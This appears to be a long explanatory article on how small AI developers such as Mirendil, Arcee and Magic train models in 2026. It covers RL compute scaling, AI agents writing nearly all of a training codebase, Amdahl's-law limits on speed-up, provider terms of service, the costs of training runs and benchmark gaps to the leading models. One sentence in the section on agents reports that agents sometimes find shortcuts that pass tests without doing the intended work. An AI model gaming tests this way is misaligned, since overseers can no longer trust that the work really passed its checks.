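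Compute was the more pressing limit. In April 2026, Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX and said that a lack of compute was holding back its training. The deal let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed the purchase. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* reported that Cursor's next model would not start from open weights and would use 10 to 20 times as much compute as earlier ones. Starting from open weights got Cursor to a competitive product quickly, but the company still needed a very large cluster later.

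### How the gains grow with compute

Spending this much on reinforcement learning makes sense only if the model keeps improving. Microsoft AI reports that over thousands of steps, each doubling of compute added about the same number of points to MAI-Thinking-1's scores. The model had seen no worked examples of reasoning when it started reinforcement learning, and it eventually scored 97.0% on the AIME 2025 competition.

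*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found a different pattern, an S-shaped curve that levels off. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that authors have since updated, notes that the finding draws on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. The formula is:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is now the highest score that the recipe can reach, C_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With R₀ = 20%, A = 80% and B = 1, the scores are:

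| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Score | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.0% | 8.0 points |
| 1 | 50.0% | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 60.0% | 10.0 points |
| 4 | 68.0% | 8.0 points |
| 8 | 73.3% | 5.3 points |
| 16 | 76.5% | 3.1 points |

The middle of this curve is almost straight, so Microsoft AI's result is compatible with it. A team in that part would see steady gains and might not notice that the gains were about to shrink. Steady gains on any fixed test must also end eventually, because no score can pass 100%.

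Microsoft AI also changed its recipe during training, raising the maximum rollout length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and sometimes transferring its progress to a newer base model. Each change may have raised the performance the model could reach, so the straight line shows what a team can achieve by continually improving its recipe, not what it would gain from more compute alone. Reflection AI likewise saw no plateau after more than 100 million rollouts over four weeks.

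*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested both formulas and found that either one predicted mathematics scores well at up to twice the compute already used. Predictions for coding and planning were less reliable. A team training a coding model can use its own curve to help decide whether to double the compute, but should check the results before paying for the next doubling.

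## AI agents that write the code and run the experiments

When Mirendil built its coding model, Mirendil-Base, a person still made decisions such as whether to pay for the next doubling of compute, and AI agents did most of the rest. The model has between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters, and the company spent less than $10 million on compute for it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), that sum covers the agents' usage, data processing, preliminary experiments and the final pretraining run.

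### What the researcher did and what the agents did

The researcher chose which ideas to pursue, judged which results to trust and stepped in when necessary. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed the failures. 杨 reports that Mirendil wanted to push the agents to their limit, so the project started from an empty code repository. According to an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, the researcher and the agents built the training infrastructure, architecture, training algorithms and data pipeline in a little over 100 days. Mirendil attributes the model's efficiency to a better architecture, careful tuning of the data mix, and faster kernels, the small programs that run calculations on a GPU.

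All the training text came from public sources such as GitHub and open web pages. Mirendil ruled out distillation and synthetic text, so the model's quality can't come from deliberately copying a stronger one. But agents now write a lot of public code, so a model trained on recent GitHub projects still learns from some of the agents' code.

OpenAI had already tried something similar with ordinary software. Its *harness engineering* describes a product that a team of agents began in an empty repository in August 2025. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, generated the initial structure and wrote the file that tells agents how to work in the repository. OpenAI found that human time and attention were the scarce resource.

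In model training, much of that attention has to go into checking, because an agent's code can pass nearly all its tests and still fail some. In each of ProgramBench's 200 tasks, an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write new code that behaves the same way. In May 2026, no model fully solved any task, and the best one passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 18.5% of tasks and passed at least 95% of the tests on 70.5%, which the benchmark's official ranking marked as "almost resolved".

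That is very fast progress, but nearly correct code can be a serious problem in a training run. The faulty random seeds in SmolLM3 didn't cause a crash, but they forced Hugging Face to throw away about a trillion tokens of training. Agents also sometimes find shortcuts that pass a test without doing the intended work, as Cursor's model did. Someone has to notice when a result looks too good or slightly too poor, and Mirendil left that to the researcher.

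The count of one also leaves out the rest of Mirendil's roughly 20 staff. The founders left Anthropic in December 2025, and the project began around early July if it ended shortly before the October announcement. The company therefore had about half a year to prepare, and it probably spent some of that time building tools for running agents.

Mirendil now offers such a tool, Lor, to others, and says its own staff use it every day. Lor coordinates hundreds of agents that write code and run experiments in parallel for days. A user can follow each agent's progress, stop it, and examine the results before deciding what to try next. Lor can run other developers' models or Fern, which Mirendil made by post-training Mirendil-Base. Fern accepts up to 10 million tokens at once, which could let an agent read several days of training logs together with the code, though it might still miss an important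 line. In November 2026, Lor was free but open only by invitation, and Fern was not yet available, according to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026).

### How well Mirendil-Base predicts code

Mirendil tested the models on seven outside code repositories that appeared after it had trained Mirendil-Base, so that model could not have memorised them. The scores are averages in bits per byte, where lower is better.

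| Model | Stage | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Post-trained | 0.193 |
| Mirendil-Base | Base | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.3 | Post-trained | 0.242 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Base | 0.243 |
| Nemotron 550B | Base | 0.247 |

If tokens average four bytes, these scores mean Kimi K3 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 59%, Mirendil-Base 54% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 51%. Even small gaps in score can be hard to close. Magic needed 14 times as much compute to lower its own model's score on private code by 0.020, which is about Mirendil-Base's lead over DeepSeek.

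The comparisons with DeepSeek and Nemotron are the fairest in the table because both are base models, like Mirendil-Base. The lead over GLM-5.3 probably overstates Mirendil-Base's advantage, because GLM-5.3 has been post-trained, which tends to worsen raw prediction. Mirendil-Base also specialises in code, whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro uses its parameters for many other subjects too.

A common objection to testing models on a company's own code is especially strong for Mirendil, because agents wrote nearly all of its code. Agents have recognisable habits in how they name things, write comments and handle errors. Recent public code contains more of these habits, so a model trained on it may predict agent-written code better than a model with older training data, even if it is no better at programming.

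Mirendil replies that it also tested outside repositories, where Mirendil-Base again came second. This removes any advantage from familiarity with the company's own projects. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because agents probably wrote some of the outside code too, and Mirendil-Base probably had newer training data than DeepSeek or Nemotron. Scoring the models separately on human-written and agent-written code from the same months would help settle this. If Mirendil-Base kept its lead on the human-written code, recent training data would be a much less convincing explanation.

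Researchers also disagree about how much a prediction score can show. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that developers should use such scores to compare their models, because better prediction has led to a wide range of abilities. On OpenAI's main test set, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its newest models.

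In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the measure is useful but objects that it leaves out post-training, and that differences in tokenizers, data and training methods make model families hard to compare. Bits per byte corrects for differences in tokenizers, but not in data or training methods. OpenAI's own chart supports the point about post-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores for predicting code, although they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is a far more capable product.

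Mirendil's larger models provide some further evidence for its methods. At the time of the announcement, Mirendil-Base-Large, with 500 billion to 2 trillion parameters, had completed about 80% of its training. Mirendil-Base-XL, with 2 trillion to 10 trillion, had completed 19%, and ifeng reports that it had already nearly matched the Large model's score. 杨 adds that both were improving at the rate the company expected. Their progress makes it less likely that the agents' code has a serious fault that appears only at larger scale.

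### How much faster agents make the work

Some of the best evidence on speed comes from coding tasks with a clear end point. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, agents rebuild existing open-source programs and must pass tests they never see while working. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, so the agent was about 6 to 49 times as fast. However, the original program is public, so the model may have seen it in training.

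GPU kernels are closer to what a training team needs. MiniMax gave its open-weight model M3 a task description, a speed test and a code skeleton that didn't work, with no solution to copy. The Decoder's *MiniMax M3* reports that over about 24 hours, M3 raised a matrix calculation from 7.6% to 71.3% of the chip's peak performance. MiniMax says experienced teams usually need one to two weeks, which would make M3 roughly 7 to 14 times as fast in calendar time. M3 reached its best result on attempt 145, after most of the other models had stopped.

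Agents can also run complete training experiments. M3 worked for nearly 12 hours without help to reproduce a research paper on fine-tuning, and it confirmed the main findings. In NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills*, Codex, running on GPT-5.5, installed the reinforcement learning software, designed a visual counting task and trained a small model on it. The model's accuracy rose from 25.0% to 96.9%, though an agent that designs both the task and the training can end up with an easy task. NVIDIA had to give Codex written guidance on matters such as where to store checkpoints, and a way to retain its goals after a long session. NVIDIA still expects researchers to set the goals and make the final decisions.

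Agents seem to be weaker at finding new ideas. One useful test is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible. People have broken the record many times, and their progress provides a baseline for agents. In NanoGPT-Bench, agents built on weaker models than today's recovered only 9.3% of the progress people had made.

Prime Intellect also found in its earlier experiments that agents struggled to find new ideas, possibly because they focused too much on changes that people had already submitted. It has since run a much larger study of 18 models, including Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each run had eight NVIDIA H200 chips for up to eight days, or 1,536 GPU-hours. OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol on the speedrun used one H100 chip for less than a day. A test that short may not show whether an agent would keep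 improving for a week or stop making progress after the first afternoon.

Even excellent speedrun results would be hard to carry over to a full-scale run. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that the winning methods would work in real training, and Magic found that many ideas from such contests did not help its large models.

Comparisons of speed also need to account for cost. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI agents can do, proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement. Below that budget agents are better value, and above it people are. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

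As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent spends $5,000 to find improvements worth 5%, then finds nothing more however long it runs. People would get only 2% for the same money, but by $12,500 they would have caught up:

5 × $2,500 = $12,500

The agent's expenditure horizon would be $12,500. An agent that kept finding improvements at a steady $1,000 each would never fall behind, so its horizon would have no limit. The example leaves out GPU costs, which a full comparison would have to include on both sides.

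These results fit the way Mirendil divided the work. The agents did the kinds of work they have been shown to do quickly, and the researcher provided the sense of direction that agents have lacked in earlier tests. But none of the studies compares a whole model-building project with and without agents. Nobody knows how long Mirendil's researcher would have taken alone, or how many colleagues the researcher would have needed to finish in 3.5 months without agents.

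The share of code that agents write is a poor substitute for such a comparison. ifeng reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic accepted into its codebase in May 2026, but writing code is only part of a researcher's job.

### Why the whole project speeds up less

Suppose that agents speed up a share p of the work by a factor of s and leave the rest unchanged. The new project takes (1 − p) + p/s of the old time, so the overall speed-up is:

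S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If agents make 80% of the work 8 times as fast, then:

S = 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/8) = 1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3

A ten-month project might consist of eight months of coding, debugging and analysis, one month of human decisions and one month of waiting for training runs. If agents cut the eight months to one, the project takes three months, and the share of time spent on decisions and waiting rises from a fifth to two-thirds.

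| Share of work that agents speed up | Overall speed-up if that work goes 8 times as fast | If it goes 50 times as fast | If it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 14.5 | 20 |

If agents do 80% of the work, making them infinitely fast would only raise the overall speed-up from 3.3 times to 5 times. Having them do 95% of the work without making them any faster would raise it more. So it matters a lot whether agents can learn to choose experiments and judge results.

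Training runs are harder to speed up. Arcee's pretraining took 33 days, and a run of that length would have taken up nearly a third of Mirendil's 3.5 months, however quickly the agents wrote code. Extra agents can even lengthen the wait, because they produce more ideas to test on the same GPUs. By the earlier estimate, testing 100 ideas on small models can take about as much compute as the full-scale run, and hundreds of agents could easily propose that many in a day. Mirendil thinks the bottleneck has moved from people to compute, data and the judgement of whoever directs the agents.

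The formula leaves out some ways in which agents can help. They can read a result overnight and start the next run, which removes idle hours that nobody had counted as work. They can also write better kernels, which shorten the runs. If the agents in the ten-month example doubled the training speed, the month of waiting would fall to two weeks, the project would take two and a half months and the overall speed-up would reach 4. Agents may also improve the model rather than finish sooner, by running checks that a busy team would have skipped.

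How often a person has to step in also varies with the task. EconoTimes describes a project at Resolution, an alignment research organisation, that translated a 1964 theorem by Heisuke Hironaka into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agents wrote about 600,000 lines in a week for an estimated $135,000, and a researcher intervened about 30 times, or roughly four times a day. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so the agents learn immediately and reliably whether a step is valid. Pretraining recipes have no comparable check, and a team may wait weeks to learn whether a change helped, so far more is left to human judgement.

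On this evidence, agents have more clearly reduced the number of people a project needs than the time it takes. Poolside, which already had its platform and data, went from the start of pretraining to release in less time than Mirendil's researcher needed to finish a base model.

### Agents that run on a competitor's model

Mirendil-Base was the company's first model, so the agents that built it presumably ran on models from other companies. Most teams in this position will want the strongest coding agents available, which usually run on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A small team may therefore depend on its intended competitors for most of its engineering.

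The leading AI companies' terms of service restrict using their models to develop competing ones, though not all in the same way. In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms barred them from using its services to build a competing product or train competing models.

The difference in wording could matter a great deal to a project like Mirendil's. A rule that covered only training data would not apply, since Mirendil-Base did not train on text that the company's agents had generated for it. But a training program written by an agent is also a model's output, and a team that runs it is using that output to develop a model. A rule against building competing products could apply whether or not any text from the closed model enters the training data. It is less clear what counts as "competing". A hospital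 that trains a model on its own scans is hardly a rival to OpenAI, while a company that sells coding models and agent software fairly obviously is.

Companies have enforced these terms against developers as well as alleged distillers. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had violated its terms by using its coding tools, but that it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. Small teams need coding agents for the same kind of engineering work that Anthropic objected to.

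Providers would probably enforce their rules unevenly against small teams. Code for training a language model looks much like other machine learning code, and thousands of customers write it for harmless reasons, so a provider would have trouble spotting a new competitor from its requests. A company that publicly credits agents with 99% of its code is much easier to identify. Losing access halfway through a project would most hurt a team whose agents have written nearly all the code and where no employee knows it well.

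A team can download an open-weight model, run its agents on its own hardware and, if the licence allows it, keep doing so whatever the developer later decides. The team gives up some capability, though less than it used to. MiniMax's M3 came just behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in a test where agents had to post-train four base models on their own. It also narrowly beat Opus on the kernel task, but Opus needed far fewer attempts, and each extra attempt takes GPU time.

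A team can reduce the risk further by keeping its agent software independent of any one model, so it can switch models if a provider objects. Lor already works this way, and Fern lets Mirendil begin to run its agents on its own model.

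## What the models cost and how close they come to the leaders

The reported costs cover different things, so they aren't directly comparable. Magic puts the cost of its largest V5 run alone at about $4 million. Mirendil spent less than $10 million on compute for Mirendil-Base, including preliminary experiments and the agents' usage but not salaries. Arcee spent roughly $20 million on Trinity Large, but that total includes salaries, data and four models.

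People use "what the model cost" for at least four different amounts:

- The final run is the GPU time for the one run that produced the released model.
- Research compute adds test runs, failed runs, synthetic data and models that the company never released.
- The project cost adds salaries, outside data work, storage and other operating expenses.
- Company spending is everything since the founding, including earlier products that taught the staff their trade.

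### What Arcee's $20 million paid for

Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* states that the $20 million covers compute, salaries, data, storage and operations, and that Arcee built four models in six months. The six months began in July 2025, when Arcee released its 4.5-billion-parameter model, and ended in January 2026 with a preview of Trinity Large. The four models are presumably the July model and the three Trinity models, Nano, Mini and Large.

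Chief technology officer Lucas Atkins told Interconnects that the team spent about two months choosing an architecture. Nano took a little over 30 days on 512 H200 GPUs, and Mini took about 45 days. Pretraining Trinity Large took 33 days, less than a fifth of the whole period. Those 33 days don't include the extra training that let the model handle long texts.

The size of the final run is easy to calculate:

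2,048 GPUs × 33 days × 24 hours ≈ 1.62 million GPU-hours

The price is harder to estimate because Arcee hasn't said what it paid per hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that customers rent most GPU time under privately negotiated contracts, so posted prices can differ from what large customers pay. SemiAnalysis' index puts a one-year contract for the older H100 at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. Thunder Compute, a GPU rental company, lists on-demand prices from October 2026 for the B300 chips Arcee used. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median price for the newest generation of chips in November 2026.

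| Price per GPU-hour | What the price is for | Cost of 1.62 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | H100, one-year contract, October 2025 | $2.8 million |
| $5.45 | Newest chips, median on-demand price, November 2026 | $8.8 million |
| $7.10 | B300, cheapest on-demand listing, October 2026 | $11.5 million |
| $17.80 | B300, Amazon's on-demand price, October 2026 | $28.9 million |

The H100 price is almost certainly too low, because the B300 is a much newer and faster chip. The B300 listings are probably too high, because Arcee rented a large block of chips in late 2025, before a shortage pushed prices up. At $12.33 an hour, the final run would have used up the entire $20 million. A price of $3 to $5.50 an hour seems plausible, which would put the cost of the run at about $5 million to $9 million.

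Part of the rest of the budget went to Nano and Mini, which took up to 0.92 million GPU-hours, or about $1.8 million at $2 an hour. Thirteen people at Arcee worked on the models every day. If each cost the company $400,000 a year (a guess), six months of their time would have cost $2.6 million. That leaves roughly $7 million to $11 million for data, post-training, storage, the other staff and failed runs.

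The failed runs may have been expensive. Atkins said the first ten days of training Trinity Large went badly, and the experts collapsed after around a trillion tokens. If those ten days came on top of the 33 days, they added almost half a million GPU-hours, or 30%.

Arcee could not have afforded to start over many times. The project took $20 million, or 40% of the $50 million that Mint reports Arcee had raised in total. Chief executive Mark McQuade told Interconnects that Arcee had committed 65% to 70% of its capital. Both figures can be right if McQuade meant the money Arcee had left at the time, which would have been about $30 million. Arcee also largely stopped working for paying customers, because it needed the same researchers for the project. The $20 million doesn't include the revenue it gave up.

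### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of people mistaking the cost of a final run for the cost of a project. The model's technical report, from December 2024, gives the calculation:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

The $2 is an assumed rental price for the H800, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China. The total covers pretraining, the extension to longer texts and post-training, but not the earlier research and experiments.

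VentureBeat made the opposite mistake with Arcee, writing that it trained Trinity Large for about $20 million over 33 days. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* also attached the $20 million to the 33-day run. This makes the run look two to four times as expensive as it probably was. The final run cost $5.6 million for DeepSeek and perhaps $5 million to $9 million for Arcee, but the headline figures make it look as if DeepSeek spent little more than a quarter as much as Arcee.

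DeepSeek still got more computation for its money. Its run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two and a half times as much as Trinity Large's. During pretraining, each of its H800s sustained about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, compared with 2.3 × 10¹⁴ for each of Arcee's much newer B300s. Arcee had stopped using 8-bit arithmetic to stabilise the run, its model activated only an unusually small share of its experts for each token, and software for the B300 was still immature. A second run on the same chips could therefore be much cheaper.

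### What the leaders spend on everything else

The final training run is usually a small part of a company's spending on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
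|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |

The two Chinese totals come from company documents, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the final runs from each model's training compute:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

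Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. For pretraining, they mostly assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00. A run at the expensive end of both ranges costs 4.7 times as much as one at the cheap end, so the resulting percentages are rough. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes video research.

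These are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the computation, because GPUs sit idle more during experiments, while researchers debug code and wait between jobs.

Purely as an illustration, if DeepSeek divided its spending as these three companies did, a $5.6 million final run would imply $25 million to $58 million of research compute not included in the headline figure.

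Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax fits this idea and Z.ai doesn't, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. In a separate article, Epoch AI is sceptical that copying helps enough, since both companies still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs.

Arcee fits the idea better. Its final run probably took 25% to 45% of the project's budget, including salaries, and an even larger share of its compute. Other companies had in effect paid for many of Arcee's experiments. Atkins described looking for published methods that another laboratory had used or that came with convincing tests. Arcee chose the Muon optimizer partly because Moonshot had just trained a Kimi model with it. It left out multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at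 once, because so much of the run was already new to the team.

The leaders spend far more. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of about $9.7 billion in total, according to figures that Epoch AI collected from press reports. Arcee's entire project cost less than two days of that training spending. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though much of that will go on serving customers. The leaders' budgets pay for many models and for research that may never reach one, so a leading model doesn't necessarily cost 200 times as much to make as Trinity Large.

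### Trinity Large against Claude Opus 4.6

Arcee released the finished version, Trinity-Large-Thinking, in April 2026, after about two more months of post-training. The $20 million total dates from January, so it can't include all of that work. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking* compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, and with several open-weight models. The table shows seven of the nine tests.

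| Test | What the model has to do | Trinity-Large-Thinking | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Airline | Serve airline customers | 88.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| PinchBench | Carry out office and coding tasks as an agent | 91.9 | 93.3 | 84.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 96.3 | 99.8 | 96.3 |
| IFBench | Follow precise instructions | 52.3 | 53.1 | 70.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer questions on many academic subjects | 83.4 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
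| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 76.3 | 89.2 | 86.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair software | 63.2 | 75.6 | 70.8 |

The first three rows are weak evidence for the claim that Trinity rivals Opus as an agent. Tau2-Airline has only 50 tasks, and Trinity leads by three. All three models solve nearly all of AIME's 30 problems, so their scores there do little to distinguish them.

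The gaps in science and software repair are much more convincing. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and Trinity's 12.4-point deficit is far larger than chance would explain. The comparison is also one of the fairest available, because Arcee ran every model with the same agent software. Kimi K2.5 beat Trinity by 7.6 points in the same comparison.

The comparison with other open models is a little unfair to Trinity because it is smaller, with 13 billion active parameters to Kimi K2.5's 32 billion. These scores also don't measure speed. Arcee AI reports that Trinity runs about two to three times as fast as similar models on the same hardware, so a customer with many simple tasks might prefer it.

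### Inkling, Laguna, Fern and Kimi K3

No single test covers all the small companies' models under the same conditions. The most useful comparison for late 2026 is from September, when Magic gave a private set of 400 mathematics problems to eleven finished models and to its own V5. The table shows V5 and nine of the eleven.

| Model | Availability | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 100% |
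| Claude 5.1 (Anthropic) | Closed | 98% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | Closed | 88% |
| Gemini 3.8 (Google) | Closed | 83% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Open weights | 75% |
| V5 (Magic) | Unreleased | 72% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | Closed | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open weights | 65% |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | Open weights | 50% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Open weights | 45% |

Inkling solved half as many problems as GPT-6 Astra. Thinking Machines Lab used about seven times as much pretraining compute for Inkling as Magic used for V5, so compute alone doesn't explain the ranking. Inkling's lead over GLM-5.3 is small enough to be chance. GLM-5.3 came near the bottom in mathematics, but a month later Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked it first among open models for cybersecurity, so results in one subject can reveal little about a model overall.

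The V5 score is less comparable than the others because Magic had given V5 only a short round of reinforcement learning, entirely on mathematics, while the other models were general products. The focus on mathematics helps V5's score, but the short training lowers it. Magic presumes that the other models had received orders of magnitude more reinforcement learning.

Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 clearly trailed Kimi K3 in coding results that Poolside collected in July. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as Laguna, which fits on a desktop-class machine. Comparing Laguna with other models that run on the same hardware would be more useful.

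Mirendil's finished model, Fern 0.1, scored 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified and 6.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.6% on SWE-bench Verified in Arcee's comparison. The gap is small enough that it could be chance, but Opus 4.6 was already about eight months old when Mirendil announced its model, and the two tests may have used different agent software. Models may also have seen some of the answers to SWE-bench Verified, which is why OpenAI stopped recommending it.

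The second score, 6.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, can't be meaningfully compared with the 61.7% that Cursor's Composer 2 got on an earlier version. Terminal-Bench introduced harder tasks in version 3.0 because models had solved too many of the old ones, and version 4.0 is newer still. Only other models' scores on version 4.0 could show how far behind Fern is. But Fern fails nearly all of these tasks, and a customer couldn't tell that from a good score on SWE-bench Verified.

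Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot, a company with about 300 employees, far more than Arcee or Mirendil. Small teams have to match K3 to equal the best open-weight models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts K3's results on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published in July. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The count probably overstates K3's strength because Moonshot chose the benchmarks, yet K3 still lost to Fable 5 on most of them.

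### The gap in months

Researchers often express the gap between models as time, because scores on separate tests don't add up to a single measure of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index.

Those two numbers don't seem to agree. Epoch AI also estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. That is how long the open model would need to reach today's best score if it improved at the usual rate, whereas the lag is measured from when a closed model first reached the open model's score.

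Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how this works. It scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 five months earlier. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4:

(159.4 − 151.6) ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

K2.6 was at least five months behind the leaders looking back and nearly seven months behind looking forward. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap, so the figures for any one pair of models are approximate.

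Results are similar on another measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60, so the 3.4-month figure understates how far GLM-5.2 was behind the leader.

The best guide to Trinity-Large-Thinking's level is the index scores of the models in Arcee's comparison. Trinity beat Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 on three of the nine tests each, so it was probably no stronger than either overall. Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on the index and GLM-5 scores 146.6. OpenAI had passed GLM-5's level with o3 in April 2025 and Kimi K2.5's by August, with GPT-5. That would put Trinity 8 to 12 months behind the best closed models when it came out. Dividing the gap to GPT-5.4 Pro by the usual rate of progress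 gives 8 to 10 months. These rough estimates suggest that Arcee trailed the leaders by about twice as long as the best Chinese open models did.

The gap also depends on the skill. By October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity and about seven months behind in working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photos.

### Why a good base model can become a weaker product

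Small companies' finished models trail the leaders by a wide margin, even though Magic and Mirendil both have base models that predict code better than DeepSeek V4 Pro's. The scores Arcee published for three stages of the same model, Trinity Large, help explain why. The base and preview scores come from Sirovatka and colleagues.

| Test | Base model | Preview, January 2026 | Thinking, April 2026 |
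|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 66.0 | 75.3 | 83.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.9 | 63.3 | 76.3 |
| AIME 2025 | – | 24.4 | 96.3 |

The January preview answered without working through the problem first. The April version had learned to write out long chains of reasoning, and its mathematics score rose by 72 points with no new pretraining run. Its academic knowledge score rose by only 8 points. Reinforcement learning seems to help much more with skills a model can practise and check than with facts it never learned. Two companies with equally good base models can therefore end up with very different products if one can afford far more reinforcement learning.

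Arcee had limited time for reinforcement learning, and Atkins told Interconnects that it still needed a lot of work. He talked about going from ten training environments to a hundred, and said long reinforcement learning runs had made MiniMax's and Z.ai's models useful.

Z.ai's releases support him. Atkins said that GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 both came from further post-training of the GLM-4.5 base model. On Epoch's index, GLM-4.6 scored 141.4 in September 2025 and GLM-4.7 scored 144.6 in December. The scores are uncertain, but the best models were also improving by about 3 points every three months. Arcee had chosen the GLM-4.5 base model as its target, and by the time it caught up, Z.ai had spent months improving the models it built on that base.

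Narrower data is another reason. Mirendil-Base specialises in code, and Magic gave up some knowledge of law and current events to get a better coding model. Scores for predicting code don't measure what these models lost in other subjects, but a customer who asks a coding agent to build software for a law firm may notice the missing legal knowledge.

Small companies also learn less from customers. Cursor could base its tests and training tasks on how developers used its product, and its model improved most on that kind of work. Arcee had turned away most of its customers to train Trinity. It regained some customer feedback by offering the preview free on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. The Decoder reports that the preview processed 3.37 trillion tokens in two months. That much use can expose common failures, but Arcee began to see them only after it had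 finished pretraining and chosen most of its data.

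## How many developers can now compete

Arcee spent about $20 million on a model that probably trailed the best closed ones by 8 to 12 months. If training keeps getting cheaper, more companies should be able to do the same. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) accept this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, but question whether the leaders would lose their advantage as a result.

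Their argument concerns compute efficiency, which is how much performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training compute:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

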